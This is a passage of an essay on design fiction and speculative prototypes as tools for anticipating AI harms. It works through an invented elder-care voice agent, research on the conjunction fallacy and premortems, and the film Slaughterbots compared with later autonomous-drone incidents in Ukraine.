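# Design Fiction and Speculative Prototypes as Tools for Anticipating AI Harms

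## What design fiction is and how a speculative artifact is made

Design fiction is the practice of making a fictional world with an invented product in it, so that people can discuss the product's consequences. One example is a glossy advertisement for the "Miguel Bay Driving Experience". The picture shows an empty road through the windshield of a luxury car, with realistic action-film explosions all over the road. In the accompanying text, self-driving cars account for 45% of journeys, commuters are bored, and a company has turned the car window into a game. Neither the company nor the game exists. The design studio Near Future Laboratory made the advertisement for a catalog of imaginary products. As Blythe and Encinas point out in *Research Fiction and Thought Experiments in Design* (2018), the format conveys both the product and an industry of driverless-car entertainment behind it. A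 reader may wonder what happens when a passenger absorbed in the game suddenly has to take the wheel.

*Speculative artifact* is an umbrella term for any invented object, film, document or story that shows a possible future technology in use.

### The terms and where they came from

Several practices produce speculative artifacts, and the terms for them overlap. Speculative design is the broadest. In *Speculative Everything*, Dunne and Raby (2013) describe it as design that speculates about how things could be, in order to open a debate rather than sell anything. They had earlier called their work critical design, which *Critical Design FAQ* defines as using speculative proposals to challenge assumptions about the role of products in everyday life. They call it an attitude more than a method, and contrast it with "affirmative" design, which reinforces the status quo. Critical design need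 not concern the future. Their Compass Table, for example, draws attention to something already present in the room, using 25 compasses that twitch and spin when someone puts a phone or a laptop on it.

Science fiction prototyping is closer to engineering than design fiction is. Brian David Johnson, then a futurist at the chipmaker Intel, promoted it around 2010 as a step in developing a technology. The writer extrapolates from real research in a short story, follows the effects on the characters, and asks what the developers should learn from those effects.

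A diegetic prototype is a technology that works, and that characters take for granted, inside a fictional world, such as the gesture-controlled screens in *Minority Report*. The film scholar David Kirby coined the term, and "diegesis" means the world of the story. Design fiction is the practice of making diegetic prototypes on purpose. Some researchers treat it as a branch of speculative design and others as a related field, but the classification matters little. Unlike a speculative design, which can be a bare proposal, a design fiction needs a story world in which somebody already owns the product, pays for it or complains about it.

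The practice is older than the name. By the 1960s Italian design was known for being chic, and some architects disliked the consumerism their own work encouraged. Superstudio drew a "New New York" with a gigantic white grid over its skyscrapers. Archizoom drew "No-Stop City", where people live inside a shopping center. Dunne and Raby brought this sensibility to product design in the 1990s. Noam Toran, who studied at the Royal College of Art while they taught there, made a set of accessories for lonely men, including a device that slowly winds the sheet off a sleeper and a speaker that breathes next to the pillow. In a 2003 paper, Alex Milton wrote that Toran had begun to explore "the realms of design fiction", the earliest use of the phrase that Blythe and Encinas report.

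The phrase "design fiction" is usually credited to the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who remarked in his 2005 book *Shaping Things* that design fiction "makes more sense on the page than science fiction does". Sterling in turn credits Julian Bleecker, who developed the idea into a practice. In *Design Fiction* (Near Future Laboratory, 2009), Bleecker explains that the essay began as a response to a paper by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who had read science fiction alongside research on ubiquitous computing (computers built into ordinary surroundings). He summarizes design fiction as "making things that tell stories". Sterling later gave the definition most researchers quote: "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change".

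Lindley and Coulton's *Back to the Future* (2015) broke that sentence into three parts. A design fiction is something that creates a story world, has something being prototyped within that world, and does so to create a space for discussion. They concede that "something" can be nearly anything, and they think this looseness, more than the youth of the field, explains why researchers are so tentative about it. They propose asking of each piece which media build the story world, which prototypes appear in it, and how those prototypes affect people and their environment.

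The definition doesn't mention harm. A promotional film of a cheerful family using next decade's gadgets easily meets the first two conditions and arguably the third. Blythe and Encinas count such films, including some by Microsoft and Philips, as design fiction, and remark that it "begins as critique but ends as technique". Evidence that design fiction "works" may therefore show only that it persuades. The useful part of Lindley and Coulton's scheme for finding harms is the question about impact on people.

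Engineers had long written scenarios, short accounts of a possible future with a setting, people and a chain of events, but these often skip that question. The best-known example in computing is Mark Weiser's 1991 account of a day in the life of "Sal". Coffee is ready when she wakes, her car warns her of traffic, and her windows display electronic trails of the neighbors' comings and goings, to which no neighbor objects. In *Research Through Design Fiction*, Blythe argues that scenarios differ structurally from design fiction because they leave out conflict, the foundation of narrative, and so stop without resolving anything. A writer who gave Sal a neighbor with something to hide would have had to deal with surveillance.

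### Making one, step by step

Suppose a design team wants to examine AI in home care and comes up with a product called Morning Call. The product and everyone who appears in it are invented for illustration.

The team begins with a current trend. AI voice agents can already phone people and hold a conversation, and companies that provide home care to older people struggle to find staff. Such a company might well have a voice agent call every client each morning to check that they are up.

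It then extends the trend in steps small enough that each could win budget approval. In the first year, the agent asks only whether the client has slept and eaten. In the second, the company notices that clients who sound confused on Monday are more likely to fall by Friday, and it starts scoring the calls. By the fourth year, the county pays for home visits according to the score. For their own scenarios, Dunne and Raby require that the technology be scientifically possible and that a believable series of events, even an entirely fictional one, lead from today's world to the imagined one. Without that path, viewers cannot relate the scenario to their own lives.

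Next the team decides who uses the product and who is subject to it. The user of Morning Call is a scheduler, who looks at a column of scores and sends out aides. The person subject to it is Joan Pryce, aged 84, who only answers the phone. She did not choose the product, she cannot see her score, and she grew up in a house where nobody complained to strangers. She has a daughter in another city and an aide who is paid by the visit. Each of the four wants something different from the call, and a scenario in Weiser's style would have lacked this conflict.

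The team then makes an everyday item connected to the product, something that might lie on a kitchen table in a world where Morning Call is ordinary. The item can take many formats. *The Neural-Wave Quick Escape Manual 2036* (2026) is a field guide to "adversarial living" among connected devices with "empathic" AI. Blythe writes imaginary abstracts, which summarize made-up studies of prototypes that don't exist. One, written with Elizabeth Buie, describes a system that helps religious people give up their possessions by auctioning one each week for charity. Six of its ten fictional users quit as soon as something expensive sells. The one-paragraph abstract lets readers question whether anyone should build the system while it is still only an idea.

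The team picks a complaint form for Morning Call because anyone who writes a complaint form has to list in advance how the service might go wrong. This one has four boxes: "The call came at a bad time," "The agent misheard me," "The agent was rude," and "I would like a different voice." Joan's daughter has ticked none of them. She has written in the two comment lines that her mother told the agent she was fine, that her mother tells everyone she is fine, and that the visits have dropped from seven a week to three. The small print says that clients cannot appeal wellbeing scores because the scores are not decisions.

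The form should look dull, and a sinister logo would spoil it. Dunne and Raby warn that people dismiss an object as art if it is too weird and absorb it without noticing if it is too normal. They also warn that obvious parody spares viewers from making up their own minds.

Then the team shows the artifact to clients, relatives, aides and schedulers, preferably in separate groups, since an aide may not speak freely in front of the person who assigns her hours. Dunne and Raby like the viewer to be unsure whether a piece is real. This uncertainty is fairly harmless in a gallery, but it could frighten a client who depends on an aide's visits, so the team would do better to tell her beforehand that the service does not exist.

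The last step is to record what people say. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a design fiction study about AI "clones" of managers, reports that the fictional frame let participants set aside the constraints of their present workplaces and talk about power and relationships, which the researchers consider hard to study through ordinary interviews or observation. This is the researchers' own interpretation of their sessions, but it gives a team reason to record remarks about who can overrule whom as carefully as remarks about the product.

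A usable record lists each harm that somebody names, along with who named it, who would suffer it, what chain of events would cause it, and whether the form already contained it. The last entry is easy to forget but important. The team built the form around one central harm, in which a client loses care because good manners are mistaken for good health. If participants repeat that harm, the team learns little except that the form is legible. But an aide might say that clients would soon learn to groan on the phone, and that she would coach them because she loses pay with every canceled visit. Visits would then shift from clients who answer honestly to clients who have been coached. This would be a harm nobody on the team had thought of. It results more from the payment rule than from any error in the AI, so a more accurate model would not fix it.

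### Harm, risk and anticipation

Here, a harm is a setback to somebody's health, money, rights, relationships or standing, whether or not that person uses the product. Joan's loss of four visits a week is a harm. A risk is a harm together with a judgment of how likely and how severe it is. The complaint form isn't enough to establish a risk, because it doesn't show how many clients say they are fine when they are not. To find out, the company would have to compare its scores with what a nurse observes on visits.

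Anticipation means looking for harms before a product is in use, while its makers can still change it. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) contrasts it with the other common approach to AI ethics, documenting known risks. One example of documentation is an incident database, a public record of harms that deployed systems have caused or nearly caused. It would have no entry for Morning Call until a real client had lost her visits.

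People make speculative artifacts with different aims, and judging work done for one aim by the standard of another causes much confusion. One aim is to provoke debate, for instance about whether a phone call should ever settle how much care a person gets. The artifact succeeds if it makes people argue about something they would otherwise have let pass. A second aim is to list harms, and an artifact succeeds at this if the harms are possible, specific, and missing from the team's existing list. The third aim, forecasting, is by far the most demanding, because a forecast needs a date and a probability so that later events can count for or against it. The complaint form might serve the first two aims very well, but it would be worthless as a forecast because it offers no reason to think that any county will ever pay by the score.

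Dunne and Raby reject the third aim. They write that predictions about technology have repeatedly proved wrong, and they call prediction "a pointless activity". They borrow a diagram from the futurist Stuart Candy in which cones of probable, plausible and possible futures widen from the present, with another cone for preferable futures. They think most design stays within the probable, and they want it to explore the other cones so that people can discuss which future they would prefer. Yet they also write that factors leading to undesirable futures "can be spotted early on and addressed or at least limited", which is a larger claim than the rest of their position supports. A lively argument about Morning Call would show that the team had spotted something only if the harms it named could really happen, and preferably were ones that a simpler method would have missed.

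### What researchers in computing use scenarios for

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available count of who pursues which aim. The researchers searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, for research papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. Of 555 records, 59 papers passed screening. The review defines scenarios broadly, as narratives in text, speech or video, and 33 of the 59 papers mainly call their method speculative design.

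The number of papers published each year rose from an average of two between 2015 and 2020 to 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. AI is the main subject of 21 of the papers, all but one published in 2022 or later.

Only 10 of the 59 papers aimed primarily to anticipate threats and risks. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to gather the needs and values of the people a technology would affect. Another 12 sought to help marginalized groups imagine their own technological futures, 10 to provoke ethical reflection, and 5 to explore how people perceive a novel technology. The topics in the threats group followed whichever technology was popular at the time, from smart homes in 2019 to virtual and augmented reality in 2022 and 2023, and then AI in 2024, with four papers. Those four papers provide very little support for a method that its supporters recommend as an early warning system for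 AI.

The true number is certainly higher than the review's count. Barnett and colleagues sorted each paper by its primary aim, so a study that asked older people about their needs and heard about a dozen harms counts under needs. They left out 167 records that were not full research articles, many of them extended abstracts, and acknowledge that a large portion of these would have been relevant. They did not look at journals of law, philosophy or futures research. Their search terms included "speculative design" and "speculative fiction" but not "design fiction", so they could easily have missed a paper that used only that last phrase in its title and abstract. The proportions are probably a better guide than the totals, though the missing phrase could skew those too.

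The review also graded how much say participants had, using a four-level scale from earlier research on participatory AI design. Three papers had no participants because their authors wrote and assessed the scenarios themselves. The table covers the other 56 and shows what each level would mean for Morning Call.

| Level | What participants can do | Papers | In the Morning Call example |
|---|---|---|---|
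| Consult | Rate, rank or comment on what the researchers present | 21 | Clients read the complaint form and give their opinion |
| Include | Alter options that the researchers first drew up | 13 | Clients add boxes to the form and strike out others |
| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, with less power than the researchers | 17 | Clients and designers invent the service and the form together |
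| Own | Design everything as equal or senior partners, with authority over the outcome | 5 | Clients decide what to imagine, what to make and what becomes of it |

Who writes the scenario varies with the level of participation. Experts alone wrote it in 19 of the 21 papers that consulted people, while non-experts alone wrote it in all five that gave participants ownership. At the collaborative level, 12 of 17 papers used workshops. Barnett and colleagues calculate that non-experts played a crucial part in writing or evaluating the scenarios in 64% of all the papers.

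That figure partly rebuts the complaint that speculative design is mostly about the worries of comfortable people, but it combines very different kinds of involvement. It counts people who filled in a rating scale about somebody else's story as well as members of the ovaHimba communities of Namibia and Angola, who walked through their own settlements with researchers and discussed what technology they wanted there. The most common aim, gathering needs and values, tended to go with consultation, the level at which participants have the least say. In the Morning Call example, a rating scale could not have captured the aide's remark about coaching.

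## Why an invented product might reveal a real harm, and how it can mislead

Nobody has ever observed Morning Call, the invented phone service for older people, so whatever a team learns from it must come from things the team and its participants already know. Supporters of design fiction think this is often enough to find a harm before it happens. They seldom spell out the argument, but it has roughly four premises:

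- A concrete case brings to mind consequences that an abstract description hides.
- A coherent plot forces its author to settle details that a product description can leave open.
- Careful thought about an imaginary case can justify a belief about the real world, as thought experiments do in science.
- A shared object lets people with different expertise argue about the same thing.

The conclusion is that by inventing a product, a team will find real harms it would otherwise have missed. Each premise gives some support on its own, so the argument can still hold if one fails.

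### Testing the premises

The best evidence that concrete prompts help people think of examples comes from a word-listing experiment. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students 60 seconds to list seven-letter words of a certain form. Students asked for words ending in "ing" listed 6.4 on average, while students asked for words with "n" in the sixth position listed 2.9, even though the second group could use every "ing" word and others besides. The question "What harms might AI cause in home care?" is like the second request because it allows many answers but gives people little help in recalling them. Joan Pryce's complaint form covers far fewer harms, but it gives people specific details to help them search their memories.

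People also neglect whatever a list leaves out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo showed hospitality managers a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can fail, with six of its twelve causes removed. If the managers had kept those causes in mind, they would have moved the missing probability into the category "all other", but they moved very little of it there. A team that ends its list of harms with "other" has probably not thought about which harms belong in that category. Participants may likewise overlook whatever the complaint form omits.

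*Evaluating Design Fiction* (Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum, 2020) bases the premise about plots on the work of the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who treated narrative as a way of making sense of experience. A story has to be consistent, follow cause and effect, and contain people who behave believably, so a designer who puts a product into a story has to speculate within those limits. The designer could write in a brochure that Morning Call "prioritizes visits", but to write a story in which Joan loses visits, the designer must decide who cuts them, when she finds out and whom her daughter phones.

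But the author may get those details wrong. Baumer and colleagues compare two fictions about giant rotating space stations. In 2019, Jeff Bezos, the founder of the space company Blue Origin, described such stations as having the climate of "Maui on its best day". In the film *Elysium*, the rich live on one with miraculous medical care, while the poor stay on Earth without it. Both stories are coherent, but coherence rules out only stories that contradict themselves. A plot is therefore more useful for raising questions, such as who gets to live on the station, than for answering them.

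Blythe and Encinas argue that design fiction can count as a thought experiment, a comparison that gives it some of the prestige of physics. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavy things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one, yet the pair together is heavier and should fall faster than the heavy stone alone. Because the assumption contradicts itself, Galileo could reject it without dropping a stone.

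Stories about products rarely end in a contradiction, so they need another way to justify a belief. Baumer and colleagues cite the philosopher Tamar Gendler, who holds that imagining a scene can produce beliefs in a way similar to observation, and that this fallible process is sometimes reliable enough to justify them. Its reliability surely depends on who imagines the scene. An aide who has made thousands of home visits can draw on them to imagine what Joan would tell a machine, while an engineer may rely more on what they have seen on television.

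Baumer and colleagues accept that no such method gives certainty, and remark that nobody would want to build a bridge based on a story about one. They also say that evaluators should not ask what an equivalent real experiment would have found. That is fair for a fiction that aims to expose people's assumptions, but one that a team presents as a warning should be tested in practice wherever possible.

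The evidence on shared objects comes from scenario planning, in which an organization works through several written futures before making a long-term decision. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes day-long workshops at American transportation agencies. The researchers put shippers, carriers, government planners and others into mixed groups and gave each group one scenario. Participants divided 100 points among possible investments, such as highways and ports, showed their votes with poker chips and explained them. When the groups compared results, people typically explained why they had reached a different verdict from another group, or the same verdict for a different reason, which a tally of votes would have missed. But no experts discussed the investments without a scenario, so the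 workshops show that such a discussion can happen but not how much the shared scenario contributed to it.

### Why good stories seem likelier than they are

The features that make a story useful for finding harms also make those harms seem more probable. In a follow-up to their word experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked other people how many words of each form they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" in the sixth position. These estimates are inconsistent, because every word of the first kind is also a word of the second. The cue that helped people find examples also made them overestimate how common the examples were.

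The general rule is that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging A and B together to be more probable than A alone. They can't be, because every case in which both happen is a case in which A happens. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer is always wrong, but 58% chose it. When the researchers attached the age to a different, unrelated man, the share of errors fell to 29%. Most people know that age and heart attacks go together, and that link made the longer statement attractive, as the links between events in a plot can.

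Motives have a similar effect. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. For half of them, the list included the conclusion that he had killed an employee, and 23% ranked this as more likely than drug addiction. For the other half, it said that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% ranked this above drug addiction, although it excludes every other reason for the killing. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when it is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not obvious. Writers of design fiction look for these qualities, and Joan's good manners have all three.

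Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension of relations and a Russian invasion of Poland, and their mean was 0.47%. Many of these forecasters had used scenarios in their work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applies the lesson to futurists in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* and asks readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to each prediction.

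The Istanbul result has a reasonable alternative explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and reading about the invasion may have reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked. The second group's higher average could then be the more accurate one. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong, and a story that seems to inflate an estimate may sometimes be correcting one that was too low. This explanation doesn't work for the heart attack result, because each student saw both statements.

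Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts a different objection from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that many such errors disappear when a question asks about frequencies. A team can easily apply this by asking, "Of 100 counties that adopt Morning Call, how many would end up paying by the score?" instead of asking how likely the story feels.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a plot. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more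 likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record didn't differ. Explaining the event had no effect beyond that of imagining it. The effect is inconsistent, but it makes asking viewers afterward how likely they think a harm is a poor way to measure a speculative artifact's success.

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people bring up *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. These people don't believe the films are true, but according to a summary that MinibearRex (2011) posted on the forum LessWrong, authors invent and select events to suit a story, so the events are not a representative sample of the real world.

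Design fiction is more vulnerable to this objection than a dull scenario is, because it depends on conflict. Conflict helps to bring out harms, as Blythe argues, but it also favors harms that make good stories. One frail woman losing four visits a week makes a better story than a rounding error that shortens ten thousand clients' visits by four minutes each, though the rounding error could easily do more damage.

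Still, the objection applies only to people who treat the story itself as evidence. Suppose an aide reads the complaint form and says half her clients would claim to be fine even with a broken hip. Her evidence is her experience with those clients, which the form only prompted her to mention.

### Experiments that favor imagining

The most popular finding in favor of imagination concerns prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining it. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people who did this produced about 30% more reasons than people who considered an event that might happen. The psychologist Gary Klein used the idea to develop the premortem, a planning technique in which a team assumes that its project has failed and each member writes down why. Klein described the 1989 result as a 30% improvement in the ability to identify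 reasons *correctly*, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and colleagues never assessed the quality of the reasons. If a team uses the technique to look for harms, the additional reasons might identify real harms or just be padding.

A later experiment did assess quality. According to Collins, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to small teams and taught each team either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior faculty, unaware of which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. The task came from a real project whose original planners had missed some serious risks, and premortem teams were also better at finding those.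 Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that imagination helps people find real harms. But it tested an imagined failure, not an invented product with characters and a plot. Researchers have only recently tested stories about AI in this way.

A premortem may also direct attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, particularly compared with people who imagined success. But they blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as weather and luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These people worked alone, so design teams might behave differently. Even so, a company that imagines the failure of Morning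 Call might well list hackers and hostile journalists before its own payment rule.

Studies conflict on whether scenario planning reduces overconfidence. Schoemaker, who published four experiments in 1993, suggested that scenarios reduce it by exploiting another bias, the conjunction fallacy, which makes unfamiliar futures believable. In his study of confidence ranges, MBA students forecast business figures such as profit margins, then widened their ranges after using scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues note that the study had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) included one and found that psychology students who read scenarios became more confident in fifty-year forecasts of things like world population and Chicago's murder rate.

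The transportation workshops tested experts on decisions their agencies faced. At an ocean port, participants judged 15 investments before the workshop and again after seeing every scenario. About 70% of the judgments changed, but average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814.

A single scenario had a larger and more troubling effect. The researchers had assigned scenarios at random within each type of organization, so a person's scenario gave no evidence about which future would arrive. Yet it influenced their general advice about the next 30 years. When a group found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgments moved in favor of it, and when a group found one wasteful, 69% moved against it. People assigned a different scenario would often have given the agency different advice.

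Considering several scenarios together had a more useful effect. In another workshop, the share of recommendations that favored committing to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50% after experts considered multiple futures. This workshop also had no control group, so some of the change could have come from a day's discussion with colleagues.

### Two sums about stories

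Arithmetic explains why one story and a set of stories need different treatment. The story of Morning Call has four steps: the company makes the calls, it scores them, the county pays by the score, and a client who says she is fine loses visits she needs. Suppose that each step has a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

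The story probably won't come true, even though each step is likely. Adding a fifth step with a 90% chance would lower the overall probability to 22%, even if the extra detail made the story more convincing.

The 24% is the probability of this particular story, but the harm could also happen in other ways. An insurer might tie visits to scores, or a hurried scheduler might do so without any formal rule. Each additional route makes it more likely that some client will lose care by being polite, so the harm is at least as probable as the story and perhaps much more probable. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to favor an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways.

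Now suppose that a team writes ten stories about ten different harms, each with only a 5% chance of coming true, and that the stories are independent, so that one coming true doesn't alter the chances of the rest. The chance that at least one comes true is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A manager could correctly judge each story unlikely, dismiss them all, and still have a 40% chance of seeing at least one happen.

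The stories' independence matters a great deal. If the same county payment rule determines whether all ten are right or wrong, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single story. Baumer and colleagues discuss the novelist Jonathan Franzen, who wrote that he could run ten thousand climate change scenarios through his head and that none averted catastrophe. If one view of human nature determines how every scenario ends, ten thousand scenarios add almost nothing to the first. A varied set needs different causes, institutions and victims, and preferably different authors.

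A team with one vivid story should therefore use it to study how a harm could come about, not plan as if that future were coming. With a varied set of stories, it can look for protections that would help in several of them. A right to appeal a wellbeing score would help Joan as well as a client whose stroke has slurred her speech and a client with a bad phone line. The transportation planners used their scenarios similarly, to find investments that were useful in most futures and wasteful in none.

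### What a fiction can support

A harm is possible if every step leading to it could happen, while judging it probable requires an estimate of how often those steps would happen, or how likely they are. A fiction can support the claim that a harm is possible. Even Tversky and Kahneman, who call scenarios potentially "highly misleading" as the main instrument for assessing probability, accept that they can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible.

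Readers still need to check whether what a fiction describes is possible. A diegetic prototype works because its author says it does, so a film about a perfect lie detector doesn't show that anyone could build one. The complaint form is easier to check because readers can compare each step with what they know about phones, budgets and proud old women.

The 70% and 5% in the sums above are made up, and better writing would not make them more accurate. Real estimates would have to come from outside the fiction, such as from records of how often clients hide an illness or how counties have used other scores. Training the people who make the estimates also helps. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training against common biases made forecasters in geopolitical tournaments 6 to 11% more accurate than a control group.

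The mere possibility of harm can justify some decisions. If Joan's score might be wrong, that is enough reason to send a nurse to check a sample of clients, because doing so costs little, but not enough to cancel a service that might also find people who have fallen in the night.

### "That is science fiction"

People often dismiss a warning about AI by calling it science fiction. Taken literally, the argument is that the harm won't happen because it appears in stories, and most things in stories don't happen. A more charitable version is that there is no sign of the harm today, several of the steps toward it exist only in fiction, and anyone who finds it imminent has probably mistaken a familiar plot for a forecast. This version is quite reasonable. It combines Yudkowsky's complaint about treating fiction as evidence with the point that a scenario becomes less likely with each uncertain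 step it requires.

Whether a fictional harm is plausible depends on the steps that would lead to it, and people who dismiss it as science fiction often don't examine those steps. An idea's appearance in a story is no more evidence against it than for it. In Damon Knight's story "Thing of Beauty" (1958), a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition and wins. In 2022, an image made with the AI program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. This example shows that appearing in a story doesn't rule an idea out, but one match chosen afterward doesn't show how often fiction comes true. Teleportation, for instance, still doesn't exist.

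Dismissing a design fiction as "science fiction" also assumes that anything unlikely is safe to ignore, which the ten stories show to be a mistake. The dismissal is also weak against a fiction like Morning Call, which needs no new science. The objection that no county would ever accept a score from a phone call is much better, because the team can ask a county.

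## Published films, objects and scenarios about AI, and what happened afterwards

Studios, campaigners and forecasters have published speculative artifacts about AI for more than a decade, and anyone can now compare the older ones with what happened. Their makers generally foresaw technology better than harm. Morning Call can't be checked this way because it never existed.

### Slaughterbots and the drones that followed

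*Slaughterbots* (2017) opens with the chief executive of StratoEnergetics, a fictional arms company, presenting a palm-sized drone at a product launch. The drone uses face recognition, evades obstacles and carries an explosive charge, which breaks open a mannequin's skull in the demonstration. News bulletins then report that unknown attackers have used the drones to kill senators from one party and, later, students at universities around the world who had shared a political video. At the end, the computer scientist Stuart Russell appears as himself and says there is still time to prevent this.

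Russell conceived the film, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, paid for it. They released it on November 12, 2017, according to *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research center. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that researchers were failing to explain the danger to the public, the military and diplomats. One senior American defense official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films, but Russell was worried about a different danger.

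The danger was scale. An army can launch only as many piloted drones as it has pilots, but if software chooses the targets, it can launch as many drones as it can buy. Russell compared this to Google serving a billion customers without a billion employees. But he told Crowder that a group with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, since human pilots were still more effective. The autonomy in the film therefore matters much more for massacres than for a single assassination.

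Campaigners showed the film in Geneva that month, during a week of United Nations expert talks on autonomous weapons (Common Dreams, 2017). It had more than 2 million views by late December and more than 70 million by 2021.

In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that the film worked very well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. Scharre accepted that the technology existed but objected to four other assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defense would exist, that governments could not keep such weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks.

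Armies do now use small drones in very large numbers. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, attributes 80% of casualties in the Ukraine war to drone strikes. An introduction to Gordon (2026), in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, describes Ukraine sending almost 800 drones at Russian targets in a single August attack. But unlike the film's drone, the typical small attack drone is a battlefield weapon that a soldier aims. It carries about a kilogram of explosive, and a person steers it by radio or through a fiber-optic cable, with AI taking over at most for the final approach.

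The film's chief executive boasts that nothing can stop the product, and Russell told Crowder in 2017 that he knew of no effective countermeasures. By 2026 there were many, including radio jamming, microwave weapons, nets and interceptor drones, according to Choussat, who reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. The film's assumption is now much less accurate, but it could become more accurate again, because a drone that makes its own decisions has no radio link to jam. In July 2026, Choussat still described a terrorist attack with drone swarms as a future threat.

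Weapons that choose their own targets have since arrived. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) reported that drones in Ukraine could target people autonomously but that a human still directed them to do so. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an incident database entry, reports that around the same time Ukraine secretly tested drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar that found and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

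On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, as Kramer (2026) reported for the *New York Times* in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. The drone ran on a small Nvidia computer, which Nvidia doesn't sell in Russia but resellers do.

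How well this matches the film depends on the account. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) has an AI-generated summary in which the drone "independently selected" the gas station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone to that gas station and the AI chose only the final target there. The AI had reportedly learned to recognize propane tanks, not people.

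In *Slaughterbots*, people die because the weapon recognizes them perfectly, whereas the three people in Zaporizhzhia died near a weapon that was not targeting people. A viewer who relied on the film would have prepared for the wrong failure, and might even have thought a drone without face recognition was fairly safe.

The Future of Life Institute had nevertheless claimed years earlier that events had vindicated the film. Its *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) said that critics had called the scenario unrealistic, but that "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield" since then. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, repeated the claim to the institute's subscribers and defined slaughterbots as weapons that use AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention. Neither text gives an example. The OECD entry treats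 the later Ukrainian test as the first confirmed case of AI systems killing people in combat, so the claim was at best premature. The claim also depended on using "slaughterbots" for both palm-sized assassin drones and any weapon that picks a target.

Scharre and the filmmakers agreed about most of the engineering. In a February 2018 follow-up, which CNAS (2018) excerpts, Scharre observed that people who agree on what is technologically feasible can still disagree sharply about how a technology will play out, and that the disagreement has as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. The film was strongest on the engineering, which required the least imagination. Russell had said in 2017 that the parts already existed and no research breakthrough was necessary, and a writer at Lawfare, a national security site, estimated that the computer for such a drone would fit in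 a package the size of a sugar cube.

### Superflux's drones and Thomas's fork

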